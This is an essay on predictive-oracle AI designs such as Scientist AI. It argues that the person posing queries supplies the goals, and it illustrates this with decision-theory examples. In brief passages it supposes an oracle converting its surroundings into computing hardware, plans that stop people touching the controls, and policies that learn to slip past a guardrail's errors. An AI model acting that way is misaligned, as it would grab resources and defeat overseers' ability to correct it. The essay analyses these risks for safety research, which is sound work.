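# How the person posing questions to a predictive oracle supplies its goals

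## Predictors, agents and goals

A predictive oracle is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and does nothing else. Someone might ask it how likely a bridge is to stand for another ten years, or how likely a new drug is to damage the liver. Several researchers have proposed building very capable AI in this form, arguing that a system with no aims of its own has no reason to work against the people who use it.

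People want predictions so that they can act on them. Whoever chooses the questions and acts on the answers therefore brings a goal to the arrangement, and an obvious worry about the proposal is that the oracle and this person together may behave much like the agent the designers set out to avoid. If so, the goals now belong to the questioner, who may also have to do the hard work of saying what they should be.

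### The terms, with a weather forecast

A farmer has hay to cut. Cut grass needs a few dry days on the ground, and rain in that time spoils it. The farmer asks a weather service whether it will rain in the valley before Friday, and the service's computer model gives a 30% chance.

The model is a *predictor*, a trained component that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. An *oracle* is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions, and a predictive oracle answers with probabilities. People deal with the oracle, which contains the predictor and may also contain code that decides whether to release an answer. The farmer is the *questioner*, the person or program that chooses the questions and either acts on the answers or passes them to someone who does.

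A *query* is a question together with its context. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, write it as a pair (X, Y), where X is the question with its context and Y is a possible answer. The output is the probability of Y given X. In the farmer's query, X contains the place, the date and the latest pressure readings, Y is "it rains before Friday", and the output is 0.3. The farmer supplies Y as part of the query, so the farmer, not the model, decides that rain before Friday is worth knowing about.

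A *goal* is an outcome that someone prefers, here dry hay in the barn. A *utility function* turns such preferences into a numerical ranking of outcomes. The farmer might give 10 to dry hay in the barn, 6 to grass still standing next week and 0 to hay cut and then rained on. The forecast contains none of these numbers. A neighbour whose well is running low would prefer rain and could use the same 30% forecast just as well.

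*Value specification* is the task of stating what is wanted accurately enough that pursuing the stated goal gives good results. The farmer seldom has to do this, because he knows his own preferences and notices when a plan is silly. But suppose he hires a contractor and leaves only a written instruction, "as much dry hay as possible by the end of June". A contractor who follows it literally will mow over the nesting birds and the strip that the farmer was keeping for seed. Bengio and his co-authors compare the difficulty to drafting laws, where people with something to gain find ways to obey the wording while defeating its purpose. They doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong conduct without listing every case.

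### The five steps of an agent

*Goal-directedness* means selecting actions because they make a preferred outcome more likely. Breaking an agent's work into steps helps show how much of this an oracle does. In *Advanced nonagent* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of advanced AI, listed five steps that a standard agent goes through before it looks at the results and starts again. He calls a powerful program that carries out only some of these steps an "advanced nonagent". The right-hand columns below apply his list to the farmer.

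| Step of a standard agent | In the hay example | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe reality | Stations record pressure, wind and humidity | Instruments and people; the oracle receives the data |
| Build a model of reality | The weather model fits the data | The oracle |
| Forecast the effects of possible actions | "If he cuts on Tuesday, will the hay dry?" | The oracle, for the actions that the questioner names |
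| Choose by a utility function over those effects | Cut on Tuesday or wait | The questioner |
| Carry out the choice | Mowing | The questioner, or someone he instructs |

The oracle forecasts an action's effects only when the farmer writes that action into the query. If he asks only about rain, he gets a forecast of something that mowing doesn't affect. If he doesn't think to ask about wrapping the grass damp as silage, the oracle returns no forecast for silage.

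A predictive oracle also differs from what Yudkowsky calls a planning oracle, which puts out a whole plan for people to carry out. An ordinary agent selects the output π₀ with the highest value of

E[U | do(π₀)],

the expected utility U given that the system issues π₀. A planning oracle selects the output with the highest value of

E[U | do(π₀), HumansObeyPlan],

which is the same quantity on the assumption that people follow the plan. The extra condition removes any advantage in wording the plan so as to win people over. It does not remove U. A planning oracle still makes the choice in the fourth step, using a utility function that somebody had to write, whereas a predictive oracle has no U in it at all, or at any rate its designers mean it to have none.

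Cutting off the last step is not enough. On Yudkowsky's account, an ordinary agent restricted to typing text is still an agent, because it acts by typing and its readers are part of the environment it optimizes. He also worried that an AI that computes only probabilities might be unable to choose which line of thought to pursue next, which would make it safe but useless, "much like a rock". Language models have weakened that worry but not removed it. Bengio and colleagues count a model trained only to match the distribution of human text as not goal-directed, and such a model is already far from useless. But they add that developers typically then make it goal-directed by training it further on instructions and human approval.

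### Three properties that dangerous agency requires

Yudkowsky's list describes what an agent does. Bengio and colleagues identify three properties, each a matter of degree, that a system must combine before people could lose control of it. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, and so its capacity to change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome has almost none, however clever they are. *Intelligence* covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it. An agent has the third property, *goal-directedness*, if it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal.

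A chess program is goal-directed by this definition because it prefers winning to losing. Their other example is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, and it takes a little arithmetic to see why they say that one version has no preference and another does. Suppose that it rains on a fraction *p* of days like today, and that engineers score a predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happened. A predictor that reports *q* earns on average

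*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

and this is highest when *q* = *p*. The accurate report scores best, and neither rain nor sunshine gets special treatment. Now let the engineers count rainy days double. The average becomes

2*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is highest at *q* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Where the accurate figure is 30%, the best-scoring report is now about 46%. Bengio and colleagues call this a preference for one class over another. It is a thin sort of preference, since it concerns kinds of mistake and not kinds of weather, and nothing in it would lead a program to seed clouds. Still, somebody made an arbitrary choice, and the choice now shows up in every answer.

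They hold that the dangers that concern them require all three properties, so taking away any one would remove most of the risk of losing control. Their design, *Scientist AI*, removes goal-directedness and limits affordances to computing answers. It also keeps no state between queries, which matters because a system that pursues a goal over time has to keep track of that goal.

All of this concerns the oracle alone. The farmer has hands and a mower, prefers dry hay to wet, and remembers from one day to the next what he is trying to do. Together, he and a good enough predictor have intelligence, affordances and a goal. Bengio and colleagues write that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, by design or by accident, with a program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and feeds the new observations back in.

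### How the proposal developed

*Oracle AI*, by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, is an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place. It credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name and summarises an early argument by Yudkowsky against the whole idea. Yudkowsky argued that anything intelligent must pick the few correct beliefs out of a great many incorrect ones, which is an optimization process with correct belief as its goal. More computing power would serve that goal, so an oracle might convert everything around it into computing hardware to answer better.

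The weak point in this argument is the inference that a system that selects beliefs will also seek the means to select them. Fitting a straight line to data selects one slope out of infinitely many, but the fitted line doesn't seek more data. Whether the same holds for a very large and very capable predictor depends a great deal on how engineers train it.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the main scholarly treatment in *Thinking inside the box*. They defined an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and reviewed methods for controlling one, from physical confinement to the design of its motives. They found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a system, but cautiously concluded that it was probably safer than an AI free to act.

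In the same year Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained that discussions of this kind took the oracle to be an agent locked in a box. He was explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute where Yudkowsky worked. He wanted people to think about a "tool" instead, and his example was Google Maps. He described the tool and the agent as two short sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes A. Karnofsky found this separation reassuring because a programmer can leave out the instruction to execute A, but a user can also put it back.

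Yudkowsky replied that "summarise for the user" is harder than it sounds. Stated mathematically, it means something like choosing the explanation that most improves the accuracy of the user's beliefs, which is again an optimization involving a person. This objection has less force against a predictive oracle, which returns a number and explains nothing unless asked. Another of his points applies better. Karnofsky had sketched such a program in code, and its first line built a utility function from the user's input. Neither of them could say how that line would work. It raises the problem of value specification at the point where the user gives the machine input.

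In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished tools, oracles, "genies", which carry out one command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-range objectives by themselves. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the book, records his view that an oracle could be either a tool with no goals or an agent confined to answering questions, and that people might misuse an oracle that works as intended. Her own notes come close to the argument examined here. She wrote that goal-directedness in the machine and oversight by people are broadly substitutes, because "either you or the machine needs to care about those goals". She allowed an exception for a limited range of tasks in which a designer can provide all the necessary direction in advance.

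Scientist AI revived the proposal in 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads its development at the organisation LawZero, which followed with a formal statement in 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper represents the predictor as Q(y | x), the estimated probability of y in context x. "Disinterested" means that the predictor has no stake in what its predictions bring about. Bengio and colleagues want training to produce a predictor without goals, whereas earlier work tried to contain a finished superintelligence that might have them. They therefore require training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never favours a predictor for what its answers bring about in the world.

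Bengio and colleagues put their system's agency in the *scaffold*, the ordinary program code around the predictor. This code sends the predictor queries and uses its answers, and people can read and audit it. A *guardrail* checks what leaves the system and withholds an answer or blocks an action when the predicted risk of a named harm is too high. Their safety argument covers hidden goals in the predictor but not people who use an honest predictor to cause harm, and they say explicitly that their guarantees do not rule out the predictor's use as part of an agentic system.

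### The argument in five premises

The case that goals move to the questioner can now be set out in full.

1. The oracle has no goals.
2. Its answers make a difference to the world only when someone asks for them and acts on them.
3. Asking and acting select some outcomes over others.
4. So the whole, oracle and questioner together, pursues the questioner's goals.
5. So those goals need specifying as carefully as the goals of an AI agent would.

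Premises 4 and 5 are separate claims, although people often treat them as one. The farmer with his forecast pursues dry hay, and a better forecast makes him better at getting it, so premise 4 looks true of him. But nobody concludes that he must write down a complete account of his values before he may look at the weather. He asks a few questions a day, he stops when something seems wrong, and a bad decision loses him one field of hay. Getting from premise 4 to premise 5 requires a further reason to think that the questioner's goals will lead to damage before anyone can correct them. Premise 5 also does not depend on premise 4. A philosopher might deny that a man and a weather model form one thing with a goal, but the man could still ruin his hay by asking about the wrong week.

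## How a questioner turns predictions into goal-directed action

The third premise of the argument is that asking and acting select some outcomes over others. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, has a standard procedure for using probabilities to make this selection. Anyone can carry out the procedure by hand, and the oracle performs only one step.

### From four probabilities to a decision

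A reservoir manager decides every morning whether to open the gates. Releasing water makes room for the next storm and protects the town downstream, but it may leave the farms dry in August. She can use a predictive oracle to make this decision as follows.

1. She lists the actions open to her.
2. For each action, she asks the oracle how likely each outcome would be if she took it.
3. She multiplies each probability by her utility for that outcome and adds up the results.
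4. She takes the action with the highest total.
5. She records what happened.
6. She asks again, with the new record added to the context.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are:

choose the action *a* that maximises Σₒ Q(*o* | do(*a*), *h*) × U(*o*)

The sign Σₒ means "add up over all the outcomes". The sum is the action's *expected utility*, an average in which likelier outcomes count for more.

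| Symbol | Meaning | At the reservoir | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | One action from the list | Open the gates | The questioner |
| *o* | One possible outcome | A flood in the town | The questioner, who decides which outcomes to distinguish |
| do(*a*) | Someone carries out the action | The gates open | The questioner, or staff she instructs |
| *h* | The history so far | Water level, weather, earlier releases | Instruments and the questioner's records |
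| Q | The probability of *o*, given the action and the history | 0.02 | The oracle |
| U | How much the questioner wants *o* | −100 for a flood | The questioner |

One stormy morning the manager has two actions on her list and two outcomes that worry her, so she puts four queries to the oracle. The first two rows below are its answers, and the other two are the expected costs that two different people calculate from them. (A cost is a utility with a minus sign in front, so the lowest expected cost is the highest expected utility.)

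| | Gates open | Gates closed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a flood | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Risk of losing the crops | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost if a flood costs 100 and crop loss 10 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Expected cost if a flood costs 100 and crop loss 50 | 27 | 12.5 |

The manager rates the harm of a flood at 100 and the harm of losing the crops at 10. The expected harm is 0.02 × 100 + 0.50 × 10 = 7 if she opens the gates and 0.10 × 100 + 0.05 × 10 = 10.5 if she keeps them closed, so she opens them. Her deputy asks the same questions and gets the same four probabilities, but he grew up on one of the farms and rates the harm of losing the crops at 50. His totals are 27 for opening the gates and 12.5 for keeping them closed, so he keeps them closed.

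The choice depends only on how bad the questioner considers a flood relative to losing the crops. Opening the gates lowers the flood risk by 0.08 and raises the risk to the crops by 0.45, so it is the better choice if a flood is more than 0.45 ÷ 0.08, or about 5.6, times as bad as losing the crops. The manager considers a flood 10 times as bad and would open the gates, while the deputy considers it twice as bad and would keep them closed. A saboteur who wanted the town to flood would assign a flood positive utility and, if he didn't care about the crops, would also keep the gates closed.

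The utility function does not always decide which action is taken, because the choice also depends on which options people consider. Suppose someone remembers that the surplus could go into a disused second reservoir, and the oracle gives this plan a flood risk of 0.02 and a crop-loss risk of 0.05. The expected loss is 2.5 under the manager's utility function and 4.5 under the deputy's. Both adopt the plan because it matches the lower flood risk and the lower crop-loss risk of the two original options. Their different values affected the decision about the gates only because they had considered just those two options, which the oracle had no part in choosing.

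Better predictions can have a similar effect. An improved oracle might identify the one stormy morning in five when very heavy rain is coming. On those mornings it gives a flood risk of 0.10 with the gates open and 0.46 with them closed, and on the others it gives 0 and 0.01. These figures average out to the old 0.02 and 0.10, and the risks to the crops stay the same. Now the manager and the deputy always agree to open the gates before very heavy rain and otherwise keep them closed. Her average cost falls from 7 to 4.2 and his from 12.5 to 9.8. The saboteur gains too, since he can save his effort for the morning with a 46% chance of success. An accurate oracle makes each of them better at getting what they already wanted, but it doesn't settle what the crops are worth.

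### What the query has to contain

The "do" in the formula, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes taking an action from learning that it happened. Suppose that over the last thousand days the staff opened the gates on all hundred stormy days and kept them closed on the nine hundred calm ones. The town flooded on two of the stormy days and nine of the calm ones. Floods were therefore twice as common on days with open gates (2% against 1%), and somebody who took this as advice would keep the gates closed in a storm.

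The manager needs to know the chance of a flood if she closes the gates on a stormy day like this one, but the records contain no stormy day with the gates closed. The 10% figure can only come from a causal model of how much rain will fall, how fast the water rises behind a closed gate, and when it reaches the top. Bengio and colleagues design Scientist AI to produce causal explanations, partly so that people can ask it about situations that have never occurred. In the 2026 paper, they allow queries about what would follow from an intervention, provided the answers are never used to train the predictor.

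The manager's utility function also affects what she has to ask, before the oracle answers anything. The outcomes in the sum must exclude one another and cover every case, so there are four here: no harm, a flood alone, crop loss alone, and both. She needs only two probabilities per action because she treats the harms as additive, so that a flood subtracts 100 from utility whether or not the crops also fail. If the two together would bankrupt the district, she would also have to ask for the probability of both. Someone with no interest in farming wouldn't have asked about the crops.

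### Going round again

On Tuesday the manager adds to the context that the gates were opened at nine on Monday and that the water level has fallen by just over a metre. The oracle now predicts a flood risk of 0.01 and a crop-loss risk of 0.60 if the gates are open, and risks of 0.04 and 0.10 if they are closed. Using the weights she gave to each outcome, the expected loss is 7 with the gates open and 5 with them closed, so she closes them.

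If the manager keeps doing this for a season, the gates will open when the water gets dangerously high and close when it drops. A visitor who knew nothing about the oracle would say that somebody was trying to keep the level within limits. The visitor would predict the gates' next movements better by finding out what the manager cares about than by studying the oracle.

The predictor keeps no state between queries, so it does the same thing on Tuesday as on Monday. If the manager had forgotten to report Monday's release and sent Monday's query again, she would have got the same 0.10 and opened the gates a second time. Her logbook holds the memory that turns separate answers into a course of action. Bengio and colleagues aim to avoid this kind of feedback whenever they want the system to be non-agentic.

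An observation can also reach an oracle through training. When the manager writes "level down by a metre" into the context, the answer changes without any change to the predictor. If engineers instead adjusted the predictor according to how well the gates had done, they would be rewarding it for its effects on the reservoir, which consequence-invariant training forbids. Bengio and colleagues do let later observations enter a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as facts for the next predictor to explain. They also warn that their safety argument does not cover a predictor trained on its own interactions with feedback from the results. The loop by itself is therefore compatible with an oracle that has no goals, provided that the observations go into the queries and are not used as rewards.

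The manager's actions so far have each lasted a day, but the formula doesn't require this. An "action" can be a whole plan, such as "open today, and close when the level reaches 80 metres". With two choices a day, there are 128 plans for a week and over a billion for a month. A person couldn't type in that many, which is one reason to use a program to pose the questions.

### How the designers describe the conversion

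Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues first described this procedure mainly as a danger, and more recently as something to build. In their 2025 proposal, they worry that somebody with military or economic aims could misuse the loop to make an unguarded agent and give it a goal such as building a dangerous new weapon.

The same thing could happen by accident, without anyone deciding to build an agent. The manager might start by doing her sums by hand, then make a spreadsheet. A colleague might then write a script to send the queries each morning, and later someone might connect the script to the motors on the gates. Each change would save a little work.

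The proposed remedy is a guardrail, run by a second copy of Scientist AI, that checks the questions as well as the answers. Its designers add that technical measures alone cannot deal with the problem and that laws and treaties are also needed. They also warn about requests for whole plans of action, since picking plans with a high probability of success may resemble maximising a reward. A plan that is very likely to keep the town dry for ten years may well include steps to stop anyone else from touching the gates, even though the manager did not ask for them.

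Even scientific research, the use that the designers most want to encourage, runs as a loop. In their account, the AI weighs competing theories, a generator proposes experiments, people carry them out or simulate them, and the results go back into the data. *Information gain*, the amount by which an experiment is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true, takes the place of U. The choice is looser than in the formula, because the generator draws experiments at random and only favours those with a higher gain. If it favoured them in exact proportion, an experiment with three times the gain of another would come up three times as often. People have still built in a preference for learning more, so the designers want a guardrail here too, to keep out experiments that would be informative but dangerous or unethical.

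By 2026 Bengio was presenting the conversion as part of the programme. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 16 April 2026, he said that he could have put his earlier emphasis on non-agentic predictors better, because the world demands agents. He explained that a user can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Asking this about one action after another yields a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation. Wiblin recalled that critics had once objected to the plan because it seemed too easy to ask an oracle about each action and pick the one most likely to succeed. Bengio agreed that he had something like that in mind, and said that it could keep the original model's safety properties.

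Wiblin's introduction to the episode says that, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. This objection is in tension with the older criticism that a few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent. If that criticism is right, predictors can be useful to people who want agents, but the fact that a predictor alone isn't an agent offers little reassurance.

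Bengio's question is a special case of the formula. If outcomes that meet both goals have utility 1 and all others have utility 0, an action's expected utility is the probability of meeting both goals. At the reservoir, suppose the user's goal is for the crops to survive and the safety goal is for the town to stay dry. With the gates open, the chance of meeting both is at most 0.50, because the crops survive only half the time. With the gates closed, it is at least 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85. Choosing the action with the higher probability therefore keeps the gates closed, but it counts a flood as exactly as bad as losing the crops. The manager thinks a flood is ten times as bad, so she would want the gates open.

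She could instead treat the safety goal as a limit. If she rules out any action with a flood risk above 5% and then picks the remaining action that is best for the crops, she has to open the gates, because that is the only action left. Both rules use the same two goals and the same four predictions, but they lead to opposite actions. Somebody has to choose which rule to use and set the limit at 5%.

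In the interview, Bengio worried most that a policy might exploit the predictor's mistakes. Suppose that an oracle badly overrates one action in ten thousand. The manager, who compares two actions at a time, will meet an overrated one about once in five thousand decisions. A program that compares a hundred thousand actions will have ten overrated ones on its list on average, and because it takes the action with the highest score, it will probably pick one of them. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues call such finds "false treasures", which exist only in the model. Mistakes about harm matter most. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a clever policy, trained separately, could learn to propose the actions that a guardrail wrongly passes as safe.

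He offered two remedies. In the first, the system would estimate how reliable each of its answers is and withhold the unreliable ones. In the second, engineers would train the policy and the guardrail together, as one neural network answering two kinds of question, so that the policy never learns to favor actions for which the guardrail's answers are uncertain.

How well this would work is an open question. Bengio said that the mathematics behind the predictor's guarantees extends to an agentic version, but the paper that followed in July proves its bound only for the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on top of it out of scope. Bengio and colleagues name both the scaffold and "external human processes" as places for a system's agency, so that its goals are in the open rather than hidden in a network's weights. That is a reason to have the questioner supply the goals, but it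 doesn't show that those goals will be good.

### Belief and preference

The split between Q and U is much older than AI. Zappia (2026), in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*, traces the expected utility formula to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people should value a gamble by the average utility of the winnings rather than the average winnings. A second fortune is worth less to most people than their first, so the two averages can differ greatly. In Bernoulli's games of chance, the dice determined the probabilities, and only the utilities came from the player.

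Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, took the probabilities from the person as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926 and left unpublished, set out a subjective theory of probability that started from his criticisms of John Maynard Keynes. On this theory a probability is a degree of belief, which is roughly how far a person is prepared to act on the belief.

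But actions reveal belief and desire only in combination. A stranger who sees the gates closed in a storm might be watching the deputy, who cares a lot about crops, or someone who has the manager's prices but thinks closed gates carry a flood risk of only 5%. For that second person, closing costs 5.5 and opening costs 7. Ramsey tried to separate belief from desire by offering people choices.

He began with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, and about which she is equally happy to bet either way round. She must believe it to degree one half. Even bets on this proposition then serve to measure how much she wants things: if she is indifferent between an afternoon off for certain and an even chance of a whole day off or nothing, then the afternoon lies halfway between the other two in value. With values measured, Ramsey could go back and measure any other belief.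 Suppose that she is indifferent between something worth α to her for certain and a bet that gives β if it rains and γ if it doesn't. Her degree of belief in rain is then

(α − γ) / (β − γ).

With values of 3, 10 and 0, it comes to 0.3. Ramsey did not work out every detail. His excuse, as Bradley (2004) reports in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, was that doing so would be like calculating a result to seven decimal places when it is valid only to two.

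In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), L. J. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among actions meet certain consistency conditions, she chooses as though she had a single set of probabilities and a utility function, and always took the action with the highest expected utility. Bengio and colleagues cite Ramsey and Savage for the classical definition of a rational agent, but add that real actors maximise only approximately and that agency is fundamentally about choice.

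Ramsey and Savage inferred both beliefs and preferences from one person's behaviour. With a predictive oracle, the predictor supplies the beliefs and the questioner supplies the preferences, so engineers can replace either without changing the other. But this separation is only as good as the predictor, because decisions depend on probabilities multiplied by utilities. The classifier whose engineers counted each rainy day twice reports a 46% chance of rain when the accurate figure is 30%. A farmer who relies on the 46% will cut and wait on exactly the same days as one who relies on the 30% but minds spoiled hay twice as much. Someone who saw only when the farmer mowed couldn't tell a biased forecast from a difference in what the farmer wants.

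It is also unclear whether Q is a belief at all. If a degree of belief is a readiness to act, then something that never acts has none. Ramsey later changed his mind about the psychology, but his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* still explains probability through action, as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. The mechanism, however, doesn't require Q to be a belief. Q is accurate if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the oracle gives 30%, and anyone can check that without knowing how the oracle would act or whether it could act at all. The numbers take on the role Ramsey described when the manager adopts them as her own and acts on them.

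David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. According to what is now called the Humean view, an action requires a desire as well as a belief. The expected-utility formula leads to a similar conclusion. If a questioner is indifferent to everything, U(*o*) is the same number *c* for every outcome. Since the probabilities add up to 1, every action then has an expected utility of *c*, so all the actions tie however accurate the predictions are.

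Some philosophers think Hume was wrong that beliefs alone can't move people to act. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that someone who believes she will need something next month can be moved by that belief today, without any further desire. Even if he is right, a belief about what ought to happen would not move an oracle, because his claim is about people, who can go from a judgement to an action, and the oracle's designers left that connection out. If the manager asks how likely it is that opening the gates is the right thing to do, and the oracle returns 0.9, the gates stay as they are until somebody who cares about doing the right thing opens them.

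## How much of a goal each kind of question carries

The reservoir manager asked only what would happen if she opened or closed the gates, then compared the predicted outcomes and chose an option herself. She could have asked the system to do more of that work. The wording of a query determines how much of her goal it contains and how hard the system has to search for an answer.

### Five questions about cholera

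A health officer runs a river district where cholera breaks out in most rainy seasons. She has a predictive oracle and can ask it about the disease in several ways.

| Question | What the officer has fixed | What she does after the answer | What the oracle must fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: "Will cholera break out this season?" | The event, the place and the time | Thinks of actions, compares them and chooses | What everyone will do this season, including her |
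| Action forecast: "Will it break out if we hand out chlorine tablets?" | The same, and one action | Asks about other actions and chooses | How people will use the tablets, and what she will do next |
| Best-plan question: "Which of these plans most probably gives a season without cholera?" | The goal and the list of plans | Accepts or rejects the plan | The details of each plan, and the comparison |
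| Success question: "What would an officer who had a season without cholera have done?" | The goal and the sort of person to copy | Copies the plan or doesn't | Who that officer was, and what else was true of the district |
| Advice question: "What should I do about cholera?" | The subject | Takes the advice or doesn't | The goal, the possible plans and the comparison |

The first two questions, like the reservoir manager's, don't include a goal. The best-plan question states one, and the right answer is what an ideal agent with that goal would do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal agent as one whose policy maximises the probability of achieving the goal it is given.

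A program can get the same answer from a batch of action forecasts, much as the reservoir manager did by hand. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes such a planner, which applies a safety limit first and defers if no action passes it. Each prediction assumes that the planner acts once and then does nothing, so a vaccine that needs a second dose in March would look like a poor choice.

### A goal that no question mentions

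Suppose the officer asks only for action forecasts. The oracle predicts a 40% risk of an outbreak with chlorine in the market well and 55% with chlorine in the school well instead. She goes back to the market well and asks about adding tablets for the fishing villages, and the forecast falls to 22%. Adding latrines upstream only lowers it to 21%, so she drops the latrines and asks about vaccinating the fishing villages instead. That forecast is 4%, and she stops asking.

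None of her five questions indicates that cholera is bad. A saboteur could have started with the same two questions and got the same answers, but he would have followed up on the school well, because 55% was the more promising number, and stopped once the risk was high enough. Each person's goal shows in which answer they followed up and when they stopped.

This makes it hard to police a predictor one query at a time. Scientist AI keeps no state between queries, so nothing in the predictor connects the officer's fifth question with her first. To learn her goal, someone would need her whole list of questions, in order.

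### The best plan and the typical success

The best-plan question and the success question state the same goal but can have very different answers. Much of the analysis of success questions comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which treats a request to a language model as an observation that the model explains by inferring what most probably produced it. If we learn that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is probably in the ground today. Similarly, an oracle answering the success question starts from a season without cholera and infers what the officer probably did.

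Bayes' rule gives the answer. Writing G for a season without cholera,

P(plan | G) is proportional to P(plan) × P(G | plan).

Suppose 99% of officers in such districts hand out tablets, which work 30% of the time, and 1% vaccinate everyone before the rains, which works 90% of the time.

| | Tablets | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Share of officers who choose it, P(plan) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a season without cholera, P(G given plan) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
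| Product | 0.297 | 0.009 |
| Share of successful officers who chose it, P(plan given G) | 97% | 3% |

The correct answer to the best-plan question is vaccination. The correct answer to the success question gives vaccination a probability of about 3%, because most officers who had a good season handed out tablets and were lucky. The wording of the question therefore determines how hard the system searches as well as what it searches for.

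An officer who copied a randomly chosen success would have a 31.8% chance of a season without cholera, compared with 30.6% for an ordinary officer and 90% for one who vaccinates. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proved that for a single choice like this one, the relative gain, here 3.8%, equals the *action-influence*, which is the variance of the success rates across the actions people take, divided by the square of the average success rate. In the paper's example, people choose equally often between options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and copying the successes closes only 1% of the gap between the average success rate and the better option's.

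Russo also proved that copying successes exactly never lowers the success rate, and he describes it as a cautious way of improving. However, *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) showed that methods that treat each past action as the right way to reach whatever outcome followed do not in general maximise performance, and that more data or larger models do not fix this.

The cholera calculation assumes that no hidden cause influences both the choice of plan and its success. Suppose instead that only districts with piped water can afford to vaccinate everyone, and that the pipes alone keep cholera out nine years in ten. The records would still show a 90% success rate for vaccination, but a district without pipes might gain nothing from it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trader who can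 tell which way a stock is about to move and always profits. A model trained on the trades but not on the trader's information learns that profit follows both buying and selling, so someone who acts on its predictions will lose half the time.

A best-plan question avoids this mistake if it asks what would happen if somebody imposed each plan, as the "do" in the reservoir example did. Code around the predictor can sometimes enforce that reading. The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* can predict the next observation with no action, overwrite the variables that the action sets, and continue the prediction from there. This handles the action correctly in the paper's simulated environments, where an action changes the next state and affects everything else only through that state.

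When a plan has several steps, a forecast about the first step alone can also mislead. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues devised, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, although only three diamonds guarantee a win. An action forecast for the first card alone also favours a heart, giving it a 50% chance of winning against 25% for a diamond, so the questioner has to ask about all three cards together.

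The same researchers trained a small model on every possible game of noughts and crosses, then had it predict the moves of a winner. Playing first against a random opponent, the model averaged 0.71 points a game, with one point for a win and half for a draw, compared with 0.57 when they did not specify a win. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised the average to 0.83. They also proved that a model retrained repeatedly on its own successes converges on an optimal policy if it starts with some chance of taking every action. Consequence-invariant training rules out such retraining, but a questioner can also strengthen the search by changing the question.

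### Counting selection in bits

One bit of selection halves a field of candidates, so picking the best of N plans applies log₂ N bits, or about 10 for a thousand plans and 20 for a million. The number of bits measures only the strength of the search, so finding the plan with the fewest cholera deaths among a million takes the same 20 bits as finding the plan with the most. The officer also applies 20 bits whether she asks a single best-plan question about the million plans or asks for a million action forecasts and keeps the best.

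If a generator draws the plans at random, log₂ N slightly overstates the effect of the selection. A more exact measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the probabilities of the plans before and after selection. It is the average, over the plans that come out, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each one's probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the usual formula for the best of N, which in natural logarithms is

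log N − (N − 1)/N.

For a million plans this comes to about 18.5 bits. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) explains that the true value is almost this high when each possible output is very improbable, and lower otherwise. The best of N draws beats a fresh draw in N/(N + 1) of comparisons, because each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best.

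The cholera example has only two plans. Vaccination starts with a probability of one in a hundred, so choosing it for certain applies log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and more searching can't add to that. Copying the plan from a random success applies only 0.018 bits. A season without cholera has a probability of 0.306, so hearing of one provides about 1.7 bits of information, but nearly all of it goes into picking out lucky seasons rather than a better plan.

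Conditioning on a success with probability *p* applies at most log₂(1/*p*) bits to the choice of plan. A success question can therefore apply 20 bits only if the success it describes happens at most about once in a million times.

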